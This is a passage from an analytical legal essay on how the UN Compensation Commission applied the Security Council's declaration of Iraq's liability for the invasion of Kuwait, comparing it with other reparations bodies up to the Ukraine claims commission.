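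Graefrath argues that states cannot enlarge the Council's powers simply by agreeing to do so. He cites the city of Trieste, whose status the Allied powers asked the Council to guarantee after the Second World War. The Council debated the request and accepted it after deciding that the task fell within its responsibility for peace.

Iraq's acceptance is more useful as evidence that it did not contest its liability. On 3 April 1991, before the vote on Resolution 687, Iraq's delegate told the UN Security Council that Iraq understood the text to follow the principle of reparations in Resolution 674, and reserved Iraq's right to claim for losses from any excessive use of force by the coalition. Kuwait's delegate complained that Iraq had still not issued a formal statement accepting the principle, although Resolution 686 required one. The pressure on Iraq limits how much its delegate's words can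 prove, as it does for the letter of acceptance three days later.

### A respondent that has neither accepted liability nor lost a war

The Council does not need a state's consent to find a breach of the peace, or to affirm that the state owes compensation. It made such statements about Portugal and South Africa without having defeated either. If the facts are as plain as they were in Kuwait, a state's refusal to accept liability makes little legal difference.

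The case for the Council's power to declare liability is much weaker if the respondent denies the facts. Graefrath could readily accept Resolution 674 because the Council was stating the consequence of an obvious invasion. In a disputed case, the Council would have to decide who had done what and whether their conduct was unlawful, which is the judicial task that Bennouna and Tomuschat said it could not perform. Arangio-Ruiz's exception for aggression would not apply if the harm was unconnected to an armed attack. The Namibia opinion could still support a binding declaration, but Fitzmaurice's complaint about untested evidence would be much harder to dismiss.

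A claims body would have to rest on Chapter VII alone, without even the doubtful support of the respondent's acceptance. The Commission is a limited precedent for this because the sponsors of Resolution 687 presented the resolution as exceptional. The US delegate told the Security Council that the circumstances were unique in the history of the United Nations and that the resolution was "tailored exclusively" to them. India's delegate said that the sponsors had urged other members to judge the text on that basis. A future respondent could quote both statements to argue against relying on the Commission as a precedent.

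Getting the state to pay would be a further problem. In 1991 the Council could withhold a formal ceasefire and keep an embargo in place until Iraq complied. It could also impose sanctions on an undefeated state, but only if no permanent member vetoed them, and the state might prefer living with the sanctions to paying.

The Open Society Foundations' *UN Entities’ Powers to Establish Administrative Reparations Programs* (2022), which considered the war in Yemen, concluded that the Security Council in theory has the power to set up a reparations programme once it has established a threat to peace, but that any permanent member can easily block it. The UN General Assembly and the Human Rights Council cannot set one up without the consent of the states concerned. They can investigate, name the parties that owe reparations and propose a programme, but they cannot make those parties pay.

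## What the declaration settled and what it left to the Commission

The argument over the Council's powers made little difference to the people who reviewed the claims, because they had to apply the Council's resolutions as law. Paragraph 16 of Resolution 687 had settled that Iraq was liable, but the Commission still had to decide which losses were direct and how much they were worth. In some of the largest claims, whether a loss was direct affected the outcome much more than any dispute over invoices.

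### A political organ with a fact-finding task

The Commission's design came from the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to Paragraph 19* (S/22559, 1991). The Secretary-General described the Commission as "a political organ that performs an essentially fact-finding function", not a court or an arbitral tribunal. It would check claims, value losses, arrange payment and resolve disputed claims, and only the last of these would resemble a judge's work. Because the Commission was not a court, he thought it all the more important to build in some due process. He left that to the commissioners, the experts who would review the claims.

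The description of the Commission as a fact-finding body is believable only because the Council had already found Iraq liable. Deciding whether a state has broken the law is more than fact-finding, and a body that had to decide whether Iraq had done so would have looked much more like the neutral tribunal Yemen had asked for.

Under the Secretary-General's plan, the Governing Council would set policy and make the final decision on every claim. Commissioners with experience in fields such as law, accountancy and insurance would examine the claims, normally in panels of three, and recommend awards. A secretariat would handle administration. Governments would file claims in bulk for their citizens and companies, because tens of thousands of separate filings could have taken a decade or more to process.

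The Security Council's permanent members had no veto in the Governing Council, where any nine members could take a decision, except on how to make sure Iraq paid into the fund, which required consensus. A permanent member could therefore have blocked the declaration of liability in April 1991, but could not on its own block a later rule about which losses the declaration covered.

The report also required the Commission, before verifying or valuing a loss, to determine whether it was direct and had resulted from the invasion and occupation. The Secretary-General recommended that the Governing Council write detailed guidelines on this for claimants and commissioners.

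### The law the panels applied

Article 31 of the Commission's claims rules, which the Governing Council adopted in June 1992, listed the law for commissioners to apply. Resolution 687 and other relevant Security Council resolutions came first, followed by the Governing Council's criteria and decisions. Commissioners were to apply other rules of international law only "where necessary". A panel therefore could not consider whether Iraq had committed a wrong at all, which is where a court would have started.

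One panel, which reviewed claims by Hyundai, the Russian power-station builder Technopromexport and two other large companies, dealt with liability in a single paragraph. Its report (UN Compensation Commission, 1998) quotes paragraph 16 and concludes that the issue of Iraq's liability is "therefore resolved". The panel then turned to what it called outstanding legal issues: debts from before the invasion, the meaning of "direct", and the effect of the trade embargo on Iraq.

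In November 1997 Iraq asked this panel for at least two more months to prepare its "legal defence" against the companies. The panel replied that, in view of the Commission's mandate, it understood the letter as a request for more time to answer the specific questions it had asked. The panel had chosen those questions, whereas a respondent in court chooses its own arguments. It did consider Iraq's answers, which Iraq sent nearly three weeks after the deadline.

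The panel said it had to determine whether each type of loss fell within the Commission's jurisdiction, whether the company had suffered the loss, and how much the loss was worth.

Wooldridge and Elias (2003), who both worked at the Commission, explain in *Humanitarian considerations in the work of the United Nations Compensation Commission* how it treated another group of claimants, about 920,000 people who had been forced to leave Iraq or Kuwait. The Governing Council fixed the payment in advance at $2,500 for an individual, and claimants needed only simple documents showing that they had left and when. A migrant worker who had lost much more could claim the rest in another category, with fuller proof.

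### Military operations by either side

The Governing Council began to define "direct" in 1991. In the UN Compensation Commission's *Criteria for additional Categories of Claims* (1992), known as Decision 7, it listed five causes of loss that qualified:

- military operations, or the threat of them, by either side between 2 August 1990 and 2 March 1991
- people leaving Iraq or Kuwait, being unable to leave or deciding not to return in that period
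- actions by Iraqi officials, employees or agents in connection with the invasion or occupation
- the breakdown of civil order in Kuwait or Iraq
- hostage-taking and other illegal detention

The same list applied to individuals, companies and governments. The Governing Council later added that the list was not exhaustive, so a claimant could still try to prove that some other kind of loss was direct.

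Under the list, many claimants did not have to prove that the act that caused their loss was attributable to Iraq. A Kuwaiti shopkeeper whose stock disappeared in August 1990 might never learn whether Iraqi soldiers or local thieves had taken it. Under the ordinary rules of attribution, that uncertainty could defeat the claim. Under Decision 7, the shopkeeper could recover in either case, as long as the theft resulted from Iraqi actions or the breakdown of order.

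The Governing Council chose to treat damage from a breakdown of civil order as direct, although earlier claims bodies had not. Alford (1998), in *Well Blowout Control Claim*, points out that a commission on losses from the Boxer uprising in China had treated such damage as indirect.

The words "by either side" went further, because they made Iraq pay for damage done by the forces fighting against it. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had all bombed Iraqi forces, and as members of the Governing Council they helped write a rule that made Iraq pay for damage from their own bombing. The rule is still defensible, since a state that invades its neighbour can expect a military response and should not be able to pass the cost on to people caught in the fighting. But it would have been easier to defend if a neutral body had written it.

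### The Kuwaiti oil fires

The rule mattered most in the claim for fighting the oil fires in Kuwait, which the UN Compensation Commission called the Well Blowout Control claim. The main source is the Commission's *Executive Summary of the Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel* (1996). In July 1993 the state-owned Kuwait Oil Company claimed $951,630,871 for planning the work, putting out the fires, sealing the wells and making the wellheads safe enough for repairs to start.

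By the company's account, Iraqi forces had detonated 798 of Kuwait's 914 operational wells by the time they withdrew. Of these, 603 were burning, 45 were gushing oil without burning, and 150 were damaged but neither burning nor gushing. About 27 firefighting teams came from ten countries, including Iran, Romania and China. They put out the last fire on 6 November 1991, eight months after the liberation of Kuwait.

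Iraq denied any responsibility for the fires and blamed allied bombing. It argued that the bombing broke the chain of causation between the invasion and the fires, making the losses indirect. It also challenged the company's documents, the credibility of its witnesses and many of its figures. The declaration of liability did not prevent these arguments, because Iraq could accept paragraph 16 in full and still say that this loss fell outside it.

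The panel questioned both sides in writing, sent a team to Kuwait to inspect accounts and invoices, and held hearings in the summer of 1996. Just before the hearings began, Iraq's representatives asked for a postponement. They attended as "observers under protest" but stopped attending when the panel refused the request on the third day.

The panel gave two answers to Iraq's argument. On the facts, it found that Iraqi forces had directly caused most of the fires by placing explosives on the wellheads and detonating them. It accepted that bombing might have caused part of the damage, and considered the evidence Iraq relied on consistent with this. It added that Iraq was liable in any event, because Decision 7 covered military operations by either side.

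The first answer, that most of the fires came from Iraqi explosives, left open whether allied bombs had caused some of the damage. Without the second answer, based on Decision 7, the panel would have had to decide whether Iraq owed anything for that part. It might have had to sort the wells by cause, years after firefighters had capped them. Under Decision 7, it deducted nothing for the bombing.

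The second answer also meant that Iraq would have had to pay even if the panel had been wrong about who damaged the wells. This mattered because Iraq had left before the hearings ended, so the panel heard less from Iraq than a court would want before making such a large finding of fact. The finding is still credible, since the company said its managers in exile had learned during the occupation that Iraqi forces were placing explosives around the wells.

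### How $951.6 million became $610 million

The Governing Council decided the claim on 17 December 1996 (UN Compensation Commission, *Decision concerning the Well Blowout Control Claim*, 1996). The panel had recommended $610,048,547, about 36 per cent less than the company originally asked for. The panel's own figures show that it did not disbelieve that much of the claim.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
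| Original claim | $951,630,871 |
| Withdrawn by the company | −$915,209 |
| Rejected: wages of the company's own firefighters | −$2,804,390 |
| Rejected: support costs at the Wafra oil field | −$250,000 |
| Moved: equipment and other capital spending | −$237,047,168 |
| Moved: freight | −$51,317,043 |
| Moved: costs shared with other projects | −$48,254,079 |
| Moved: clearing unexploded ordnance | −$994,435 |
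| Award | $610,048,547 |

The panel moved $337.6 million to the company's other claims and rejected only about $3.1 million, or 0.3 per cent of the original claim. Alford also stresses that the panel deferred this money and did not find it unreasonable or impossible to verify.

Most of the transfer concerned equipment. The company had claimed the full price of items it went on using to rebuild the oil industry after the fires were out. The panel assigned 22 per cent of their value to the firefighting claim, based on the whole period of use, and left 78 per cent to the claim for damaged property. It treated freight the same way. For costs that the firefighters shared with other projects, such as project management, it kept 80 per cent in the firefighting claim and moved 20 per cent. Another panel returned to the firefighting costs in a report on the oil sector by the UN Compensation Commission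 (1999).

Although the rejected wages were a small sum, they show that causation could still be an issue when the panel was calculating compensation. The company had paid the firefighters for work they had actually done on the fires. But the panel thought the company would have had to pay these salaries even without an invasion, and the company had given no details to show otherwise.

### The trade embargo

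The Security Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq and occupied Kuwait on 6 August 1990, four days after the invasion. It lifted the embargo on Kuwait in April 1991 but kept the one on Iraq. Firms that had traded with either country lost business, and many would not have lost any if Iraq had not invaded. The Governing Council nonetheless excluded losses due solely to the embargo from compensation.

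The UN Compensation Commission explained its exclusion of embargo losses in Decision 15, *Compensation for Business Losses Resulting from Iraq's Unlawful Invasion and Occupation* (1993). It reasoned that although the embargo was a response to the invasion, the link between the invasion and these losses was "not sufficiently direct". The exclusion also covered the embargo's wider economic effects, such as a temporary rise in the price of oil and the cost to exporters of finding new markets.

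This is hard to reconcile with the rule on bombing. The bombing was also a response to the invasion, carried out by other states and authorised by the Security Council. If a decision by other states breaks the chain of causation in one case, it should do so in the other. Alford quotes a 1923 ruling by an earlier claims commission that the distinction between direct and indirect damage is "frequently illusory and fanciful".

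The explanation is probably practical. Most of the bombing damage was in Iraq and Kuwait, and the rule on military operations covered only seven months. The embargo affected firms throughout the world, and the part aimed at Iraq was still in force when the Governing Council made its decision. Embargo claims could have grown without obvious limit, and they would all have competed for the same share of Iraq's oil income. That is a good reason to limit compensation, but the limit is a policy decision about how much Iraq should pay for, presented as a question of causation.

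Many firms had suffered from both the invasion and the embargo. The Governing Council addressed their losses in a paragraph of Decision 9, the UN Compensation Commission's *Propositions and Conclusions on Compensation for Business Losses* (1992), and explained that paragraph in Decision 15. Iraq had to pay for a loss if the firm would have suffered it as a direct result of the invasion even without the embargo, but not if the loss would have disappeared without the embargo. When the invasion and the embargo were parallel causes, each enough to account for the whole loss, the firm recovered in full. The panel then deducted any loss the firm could reasonably have avoided.

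### A firm hurt by both

Suppose that an Italian manufacturer of air conditioners claimed $1.6 million for four losses.

| Loss | Claimed | Cause | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock looted from a warehouse in Kuwait City in August 1990 | $600,000 | Invasion | $600,000 |
| Profit on a contract to supply a Kuwaiti hospital in October 1990 | $500,000 | Invasion and embargo in parallel | $350,000 |
| Profit on a contract to supply a shop in Baghdad in October 1991 | $400,000 | Embargo alone | $0 |
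| Higher fuel bills at the factory in Italy | $100,000 | Wider effects of the embargo | $0 |
| Total | $1,600,000 | | $950,000 |

The stock is the easy part. The looting followed from the invasion, and the embargo had nothing to do with it.

The embargo made it illegal to deliver to the hospital in October 1990, but the sale would have failed even without it because Kuwait was under occupation, the hospital had stopped ordering equipment, and ships could not safely reach the port. The manufacturer can therefore recover the whole profit, from which the panel deducts the $150,000 the manufacturer would have made by selling the same units to another buyer it turned down.

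By October 1991 the fighting was over and the shop in Baghdad still wanted its order. Only the embargo prevented delivery, so the manufacturer gets no compensation for that contract. It also gets none for its fuel bills, because the Governing Council treated the higher oil price as an effect of the embargo.

If the hospital had still been ordering equipment in October 1990 and a safe route had been open, the embargo alone would have stopped the sale, and the award would fall from $950,000 to $600,000. A finding about one hospital would thus reduce the award by more than a third, even though Iraq's liability under paragraph 16 would stay the same.

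Under Decision 9, Iraq was not liable for transactions that a firm only expected on the basis of past dealings. If the manufacturer had expected another order only because the hospital had placed one every year, it would have recovered nothing for that sale.

### Debts from before the invasion

The Security Council left Iraq's debts from before 2 August 1990 to "the normal mechanisms". Neither it nor the Governing Council said how to determine whether a debt arose before that date, so the panels had to decide.

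Some governments argued in the Hyundai and Technopromexport case that these words excluded nothing and meant only that creditors could use other forums as well as the Commission. The panel disagreed, reasoning that the Council must have included the clause for a purpose, especially as the earlier resolutions on Iraq's liability had not contained it. Since no treaty or rule explained how to read a Council resolution, the panel applied the rules for interpreting treaties, with some caution.

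The clause could exclude some claims under a contract and not others. Technopromexport had finished about a quarter of a power station at Youssifiyah in Iraq when the invasion stopped the work. The cost of evacuating its staff was a new loss, but an unpaid bill for work completed years earlier was an old debt. The panel set the cutoff at three months before the invasion, so a contractor could not recover through the Commission for work done before 2 May 1990.

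Another panel set a different limit for claims by Egyptian workers in Iraq, who had paid their savings into Iraqi banks for transfer to Egypt. The transfers stopped after the invasion. According to the UN Compensation Commission's *Final Report and Recommendations of the Panel of Commissioners* (1997), Egypt filed about 1.24 million claims for these savings, worth about $491 million. By number, that is nearly half of all the claims the Commission received.

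In 1995 the panel decided that the Commission had jurisdiction only over deposits made on or after 2 July 1990, a date based on how long a transfer could be expected to take. Money that a worker had deposited in the spring should presumably have reached Egypt before August, so the invasion could not explain why it had not arrived. Egypt asked for a different calculation that would have included earlier deposits. Iraq argued that it owed nothing for the $13 million deposited in the month before the invasion.

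The cut-off excluded most of the money Egypt had claimed. For deposits from 2 July onwards, Egypt could produce bank payment orders worth $84,751,554, about 17 per cent of the total, covering 224,602 claims. The other workers may well have had a good claim to their savings, but they had to pursue it outside the Commission.

Even within the permitted dates, the workers depended on records they did not control. Iraq had earlier said that the payment orders issued after 2 August totalled $118 million, well above what Egypt could document. Egypt said that the missing orders had been lost when communications broke down, and asked the panel to make Iraq explain its figure. The secretariat passed on the request twice, but Iraq did not reply.

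A court might have held this silence against Iraq, but the panel declined to investigate further. It doubted that another request would produce anything useful, noted that Egypt had raised the matter late, and thought such an inquiry did not suit the Commission's work. It also could not pay people whose names it did not have. The Governing Council approved the panel's recommendations on 1 October 1997, in the UN Compensation Commission's *Decision Concerning the Egyptian Workers' Claims* (1997).

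The two panels interpreted the same clause, but one set the cut-off three months before the invasion and the other set it one month before. The difference is reasonable if a construction bill normally takes longer to settle than a bank transfer. It also shows that the Council left much open in a clause that seemed to contain an exact date.

### Soldiers, detainees and the cost of the war

In Decision 11 of June 1992, the Governing Council barred members of the coalition forces from claiming for injuries from their part in the campaign unless Iraq had taken them prisoner and mistreated them in violation of the laws of war. Those prisoners also had to meet the general criteria for compensation.

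The panel for injury and death claims had to decide who counted as a member of the coalition forces. The UN Compensation Commission's *Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners Concerning Individual Claims* (1994) allowed claims for Kuwaiti soldiers killed or injured on the day of the invasion or just afterwards, because the coalition did not yet exist. It also allowed claims by members of the Kuwaiti resistance. The exclusion applied only to Kuwaiti units that had joined the coalition's command.

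The same panel considered claims from people with Jordanian passports whom Kuwaitis had arrested in the last days of the war and held in Saudi Arabia, in camps for Iraqi prisoners. Some said that the people running the camps had tortured them. The panel found these claims well substantiated and thought that general principles of law would entitle the victims to claim compensation. But it refused to recommend payment from the fund, because the people responsible and the places where they acted were outside Iraq's control.

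Iraq did not control Allied aircraft either, but the rule on military operations covered bombing and, in the panel's view, did not cover mistreatment in a camp. Neither the camps nor the bombing would have existed without the invasion, so causation alone does not explain why bombing victims could recover and the detainees could not. The result is easier to defend on grounds of fairness to Iraq, since torture is not a normal consequence of resisting an invasion. The detainees still had a strong claim, but no obvious forum in which to bring it.

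In Decision 19 of 1994, "Military Costs", the Governing Council of the UN Compensation Commission confirmed that coalition governments could not claim the costs of their forces from Iraq. A Kuwaiti whose house was destroyed by an American bomb could still claim compensation from Iraq.

### Who decided what

The main questions in a claim were divided between three levels.

| Question | Who decided it | Answer |
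|---|---|---|
| Was Iraq liable for direct losses from the invasion and occupation? | Security Council | Yes |
| Could environmental damage count? | Security Council | Yes |
| Could the Commission award old debts? | Security Council, with panels setting the cut-off dates | No |
| Did it matter which side's military operations caused the damage? | Governing Council | No |
| Was the embargo alone enough? | Governing Council | No |
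| Could coalition soldiers claim? | Governing Council | Only mistreated prisoners of war |
| Could governments claim the coalition's war costs? | Governing Council | No |
| How much did a person receive for having to leave? | Governing Council | A fixed sum |
| Did the invasion cause this particular loss? | Panels | Depended on the evidence |
| How much was a loss worth if no fixed sum applied? | Panels | Depended on the evidence |

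The Governing Council also made the final decision on the panels' recommendations, but it could not review the evidence in each case. Panels decided whether documents were convincing, whether a firm could have found another buyer, and whether a missing relative could be presumed dead. In the injury and death claims, the panel paid families whose documents supported that presumption and told the others they could file again if they ever received confirmation of the death.

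The declaration alone would not have made millions of claims manageable, because paragraph 16 does not address losses caused by looters, allied bombs or the embargo. Without the Governing Council's general rules on these losses, each panel would have had to trace who caused each one, and panels might have reached different answers. But the Governing Council could make such rules only because the Security Council had already named the party that would pay.

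## Liability findings from treaties, courts and the General Assembly

The United Nations Compensation Commission is the only mass-claims body that started from a Security Council declaration of liability. Other bodies had to get the finding from the responsible state in a peace treaty, from arbitrators, from the International Court of Justice, or from a group of other states. The source determines whether the respondent has to accept the finding and how much the claims body still has to decide.

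### Germany's acceptance after the First World War

In Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles of 28 June 1919, Germany accepted responsibility for all the loss and damage that the Allied countries and their nationals had suffered in the war. Germany thus made the finding jointly with the victors, although it had almost no part in the negotiations and signed under threat of renewed fighting. In Article 232, the Allies recognised that Germany could not afford complete reparation and limited its duty to pay to listed kinds of damage, mostly to civilians. In 1921 the Reparation Commission fixed the total at 132 billion gold marks.

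The US Senate refused to approve the treaty, so the United States made a separate peace with Germany in August 1921 and secured the same rights to reparation. A year later the two governments set up a commission to decide American claims. Each appointed one member, and an umpire decided when the members disagreed. This commission issued the 1923 ruling that Alford quotes, which rejected separating direct from indirect damage.

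Because liability was settled, the families of Americans who died when a German submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania* in May 1915 did not have to prove that the attack was unlawful. The commission only had to decide which losses counted and how much they were worth. It rejected claims by insurers who had paid out on passengers' lives earlier than they expected.

The sabotage claims were much harder to prove. In July 1916, while the United States was still neutral, a munitions depot on Black Tom Island in New York harbour blew up. Six months later a shell factory at Kingsland, New Jersey, burned down. Germany denied that its agents had caused either. The commission dismissed the claims in 1930 for lack of proof, then reopened them because of evidence of fraud on the German side. It found Germany responsible only in 1939, after the German member had withdrawn, and awarded about $50 million.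 West Germany made the last payment in 1979, under a later settlement.

Germany had accepted liability for its agents' wartime acts, but that did not help determine who had started a fire. Identifying those responsible for the Black Tom explosion took 23 years.

### Eritrea and Ethiopia

Eritrea and Ethiopia fought a border war from May 1998 to June 2000, and neither admitted breaking the law. Their peace agreement, signed in Algiers on 12 December 2000, created the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission without finding either state liable. The Commission had five arbitrators, and both states agreed in advance to be bound by its decisions.

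The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission decided liability before damages. Between July 2003 and December 2005 it issued liability awards on subjects including the treatment of prisoners of war, the conduct of troops at the front and the expulsion of civilians. It required clear and convincing evidence, and found each state liable for some, but not all, of the violations alleged against it. On 17 August 2009 it awarded $174,036,520 in damages to Ethiopia and $163,520,865 to Eritrea.

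The arbitrators decided liability and compensation in separate stages, as in the claim over the Stela of Matara, an ancient monument damaged by an explosion during Ethiopia's occupation of part of Eritrea. In April 2004 they held Ethiopia liable as the occupying power, although they had no evidence that anyone more senior than a few soldiers had ordered the explosion. More than five years later they set the compensation at $50,000.

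Ethiopia also gained less from a finding of liability than it had hoped. In December 2005 the arbitrators held that Eritrea had violated the ban on the use of force by attacking the town of Badme in May 1998. Ethiopia then claimed for a large part of the cost of the war, but the arbitrators decided that Eritrea owed only for losses proximately caused by the attack, meaning those linked to it closely enough in law. They also worried that heavy liability for acts that complied with the laws of war would weaken a state's reason to obey those laws. The panels for Iraq could not narrow Iraq's liability like this, because paragraph 16 covered every direct loss from the invasion.

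This is the fairest of the methods, since both respondents could contest everything before a neutral tribunal. But it was slow. Although the two governments had grouped their losses into a few dozen claims and hoped for a result within three years of the filing deadline in December 2001, the process took more than seven. No public record shows that either government has paid.

### The register of damage from Israel's wall

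An advisory opinion can provide a judicial finding without the respondent's consent, because the International Court of Justice gives the opinion to the UN organ that requested it, not to the parties. In December 2003 the General Assembly asked the Court about the barrier Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. On 9 July 2004 the Court advised, by fourteen votes to one, that building the barrier in occupied territory was unlawful and that Israel had to compensate the people and companies whose property it had damaged.

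Israel had argued only that the Court should not answer the question, and did not submit a full defence of the wall. Thomas Buergenthal, the American judge who voted against, thought the Court lacked the facts it needed, especially on the attacks that Israel said the wall was meant to stop. His objection resembles Fitzmaurice's in the Namibia case.

The General Assembly created a register of damage in December 2006, with an office in Vienna. Its staff have collected tens of thousands of claims, and a three-member board decides which to record, checking among other things that the wall caused the damage. The board does not value losses or award compensation. The UN's principal court found Israel liable, but its opinion is not formally binding and Israel rejects it. No body exists to decide the claims.

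### Why the Council could not act on Ukraine

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Identification and attribution were about as easy as they had been in Kuwait, because Russia sent its own army across the border and said so. It disputed the law rather than the facts, claiming self-defence.

Unlike Iraq, Russia holds a permanent seat on the Security Council. On 25 February it vetoed a draft resolution deploring its aggression. Eleven members voted in favour, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Russia would also have vetoed a declaration like paragraph 16 of Resolution 687. Because such a declaration would fall under Chapter VII, Russia would not have had to abstain as a party to the dispute.

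No court could rule on the whole war either. Russia has not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Ukraine sued under the Genocide Convention instead, and in February 2024 the Court held that this treaty did not allow it to decide whether Russia's use of force was unlawful. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for widespread violations in Ukraine, but postponed its decision on compensation. Its jurisdiction over Russia covers only events up to September 2022, because the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which the court belongs, expelled Russia that March.

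### Resolution ES-11/5

Supporters of Ukraine turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In Resolution ES-11/1 of 2 March 2022, the Assembly deplored Russia's aggression by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. On 14 November it addressed compensation in Resolution ES-11/5, which passed by 94 votes to 14, with 73 abstentions.

In Resolution ES-11/5, the General Assembly recognised that Russia must bear the legal consequences of its wrongful acts, including making reparation for the damage. It also recognised the need for an international mechanism to provide that reparation, and recommended that states work with Ukraine to create a register of damage. It did not set up a claims body, define which losses counted or order anyone to pay.

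At least 47 states that had voted to deplore the invasion did not vote for the resolution on reparation. The 94 states in favour were slightly less than half of the UN's 193 members, but the resolution passed easily because abstentions do not count. India, which abstained, doubted that an Assembly resolution gave such a process a valid legal basis and warned against setting a precedent without proper legal scrutiny. China, which voted against, argued that the Assembly was not a judicial body and could not determine a state's legal responsibility. Russia called the provisions legally void and complained that the UN would have no control over the mechanism.

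China's objection resembles the one Britain and France made about the Security Council during the 1976 debate on Angola. It is not very persuasive against the first part of the resolution, which only restates an existing duty. But the Assembly can only recommend on such matters, so Russia was free to ignore its view. The vote gave other states political support for a claims body, though they still had to find a legal basis for it.

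### From a register to a commission

In May 2023 the Council of Europe set up the Register of Damage for Ukraine, based in The Hague. Anyone who has suffered a loss can file a claim online, and the register's staff check whether it meets the criteria for recording. The office in Vienna does the same job for the wall, but the founders of the Ukraine register designed it as the first of three parts. The second is a commission to decide the claims, and the third would be a fund to pay them.

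When states signed the convention creating the commission, the register had 86,000 claims and its members were 44 states and the European Union, according to commonspace.eu's *Council of Europe launches new International Claims Commission for Ukraine*. Anderson's *In the digital realm of the “RD4U”* (2026) reports that it had about 200,000 claims by November 2026. All 43 categories of claim have been open since 30 September 2026, according to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10 of required* (2026). They range from the death of a relative and the loss of a home to damage to businesses, cultural heritage and the environment.

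The commission's powers come from the Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2025), which states signed in The Hague on 16 December 2025. Panels of three commissioners will examine claims and recommend awards. A steering body of nine to fifteen member states will write the rules and either approve each recommendation or send it back with reasons. An assembly of all members will oversee both. The structure resembles the UN Compensation Commission's.

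If Ukraine or Russia sits on the steering body, it may not vote on appointing commissioners, on the rules for evidence and compensation, or on awards. This is an improvement on the Governing Council, where the coalition states faced no such restriction. If either Ukraine or Russia is a member without a seat on the steering body, it may attend and present its position.

### What the Ukraine commission can take as given

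Under Article 3(4) of the convention, the Ukraine commission must treat Russia as responsible for all damage, loss or injury resulting from its internationally wrongful acts. The provision's obvious model is paragraph 16 of Resolution 687.

Article 3(4) can, however, be read narrowly, as merely repeating the general rule that a state is responsible for the damage its wrongful acts cause. On that reading, a panel would have to find a wrongful act behind each loss. Article 3(1) supports this reading because it limits the commission to claims for damage from internationally wrongful acts by Russia.

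But Article 3(1) also lists some of those acts. It refers to "its aggression in violation of the Charter" as an established fact. The next phrase covers "any violations" of humanitarian and human rights law, which leaves open whether a given violation took place. On the better reading, panels can therefore take the aggression as proved but must still decide whether a particular war crime or abuse took place if a claim depends on it.

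The distinction affects ordinary claims. Suppose that a Russian missile hits a railway bridge that Ukrainian troops are using, and the blast destroys a bakery nearby. The strike may have been lawful under the rules on targeting, so a claim based only on violations of those rules could fail. If the wrongful act is the invasion itself, the baker needs to show only that the war destroyed the bakery.

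Owners have no assurance of compensation for damage caused by Ukraine's own forces, such as a flat wrecked by debris from an air-defence missile. For Kuwait, the Governing Council covered damage from military operations "by either side", but the convention contains no such phrase. The steering body could adopt a similar rule, on the reasoning that Ukraine would not have fired air-defence missiles over Kharkiv without the invasion.

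The same choice would determine how to treat claims from the collapse of the Kakhovka dam, which flooded towns along the lower Dnipro in June 2023. Russian forces controlled the dam at the time, and Russia and Ukraine blame each other for its destruction. A rule covering all military operations would let flooded households receive compensation without proof of who destroyed the dam. Without such a rule, a panel might have to decide who destroyed it, with Russia absent.

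The convention requires only that Russia's acts caused the damage, not that the loss be "direct". It leaves the steering body to write the standards for compensation, which the assembly must approve. The steering body will therefore have to decide which losses qualify, as the Governing Council did for the embargo and lost business, but with less guidance than the Security Council gave the Governing Council.

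The convention already limits claims to losses that occurred in Ukraine, in its maritime zones or on a Ukrainian ship or aircraft, so an Egyptian baker who paid more for flour because of the war cannot claim. The wrongful act must also have occurred on or after 24 February 2022, which excludes the first eight years of the conflict, including the shooting down of flight MH17 in July 2014. Members can amend the convention to cover acts from 20 February 2014, but only if every member approves.

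Panels can use court judgments as well as presumptions. They must take account of relevant judgments by international courts, where appropriate, and may consider those of national courts. The judgment of the European Court of Human Rights could therefore save them from reinvestigating some violations.

### Why the convention does not bind Russia

Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state expressly accepts them in writing. Without this rule, a group of states could claim another state's property by agreeing among themselves that it owed a debt. The rule also limits treaties that decide in advance who will pay for an accident, such as those on nuclear power.

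The exception for aggressors in Article 75 probably does not help, because it depends on measures taken under the UN Charter. Ukraine has only the General Assembly's recommendation, and it is hard to see how a recommendation could oblige Russia to accept a commission's awards.

Article 3(4) is therefore an instruction to the Ukraine commission and a commitment among its members. Those members must treat an award as settling all questions of fact and law about a claim, but only for the purposes of the commission's work, so a German judge hearing a separate lawsuit against Russia could reach a different conclusion.

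None of this removes Russia's duty to compensate, but Russia can argue that no body with authority over it has established the wrongs or set the amount owed, whereas Iraq could not plausibly make either argument.

Russia can join at any time, if it makes a declaration with three parts:

- It accepts its responsibility under international law for the damage from its wrongful acts in or against Ukraine, including its aggression.
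- It agrees to honour the commission's decisions and to provide the money for the awards, "or some other amount agreed to by Ukraine".
- It agrees to reimburse the other members for what they have spent on the commission.

The commission's assembly would have to be satisfied with the declaration. Russia would then pay the running costs from the date the convention entered into force. It could leave, but its withdrawal would normally take effect only after ten years, compared with one year for other members.

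Under these terms, Russia would in effect have to do what the Security Council demanded of Iraq in Resolution 686, and more. A nuclear-armed state is very unlikely to agree without the kind of pressure Iraq was under, unless acceptance is part of a wider settlement. The phrase "some other amount" leaves room for such a settlement, since Ukraine could accept a lump sum smaller than the total awards. Russia may also ask to attend as an observer, which requires no such declaration under the convention.

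### Awards without an assured payer

Under Article 21, the members expect Russia to fund the compensation, and they do not have to pay any of it themselves. Their contributions pay for staff, offices and panels, so a claimant could win a final award and receive no money. The claimant could not enforce the award in a member state's courts unless that state's law expressly allowed it.

The most obvious source of money is the Russian central bank's frozen reserves, of which about €210 billion is in the European Union. But international law generally protects a foreign central bank's property from seizure, and European governments have disagreed over whether they may use the reserves. In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion from joint borrowing instead of from the reserves.

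The Ukraine commission cannot order states to hand over assets, whereas the Security Council did so with Iraq's oil money. The commission can consider how to distribute money once others have found some, perhaps through the planned fund.

### Signatures and ratifications

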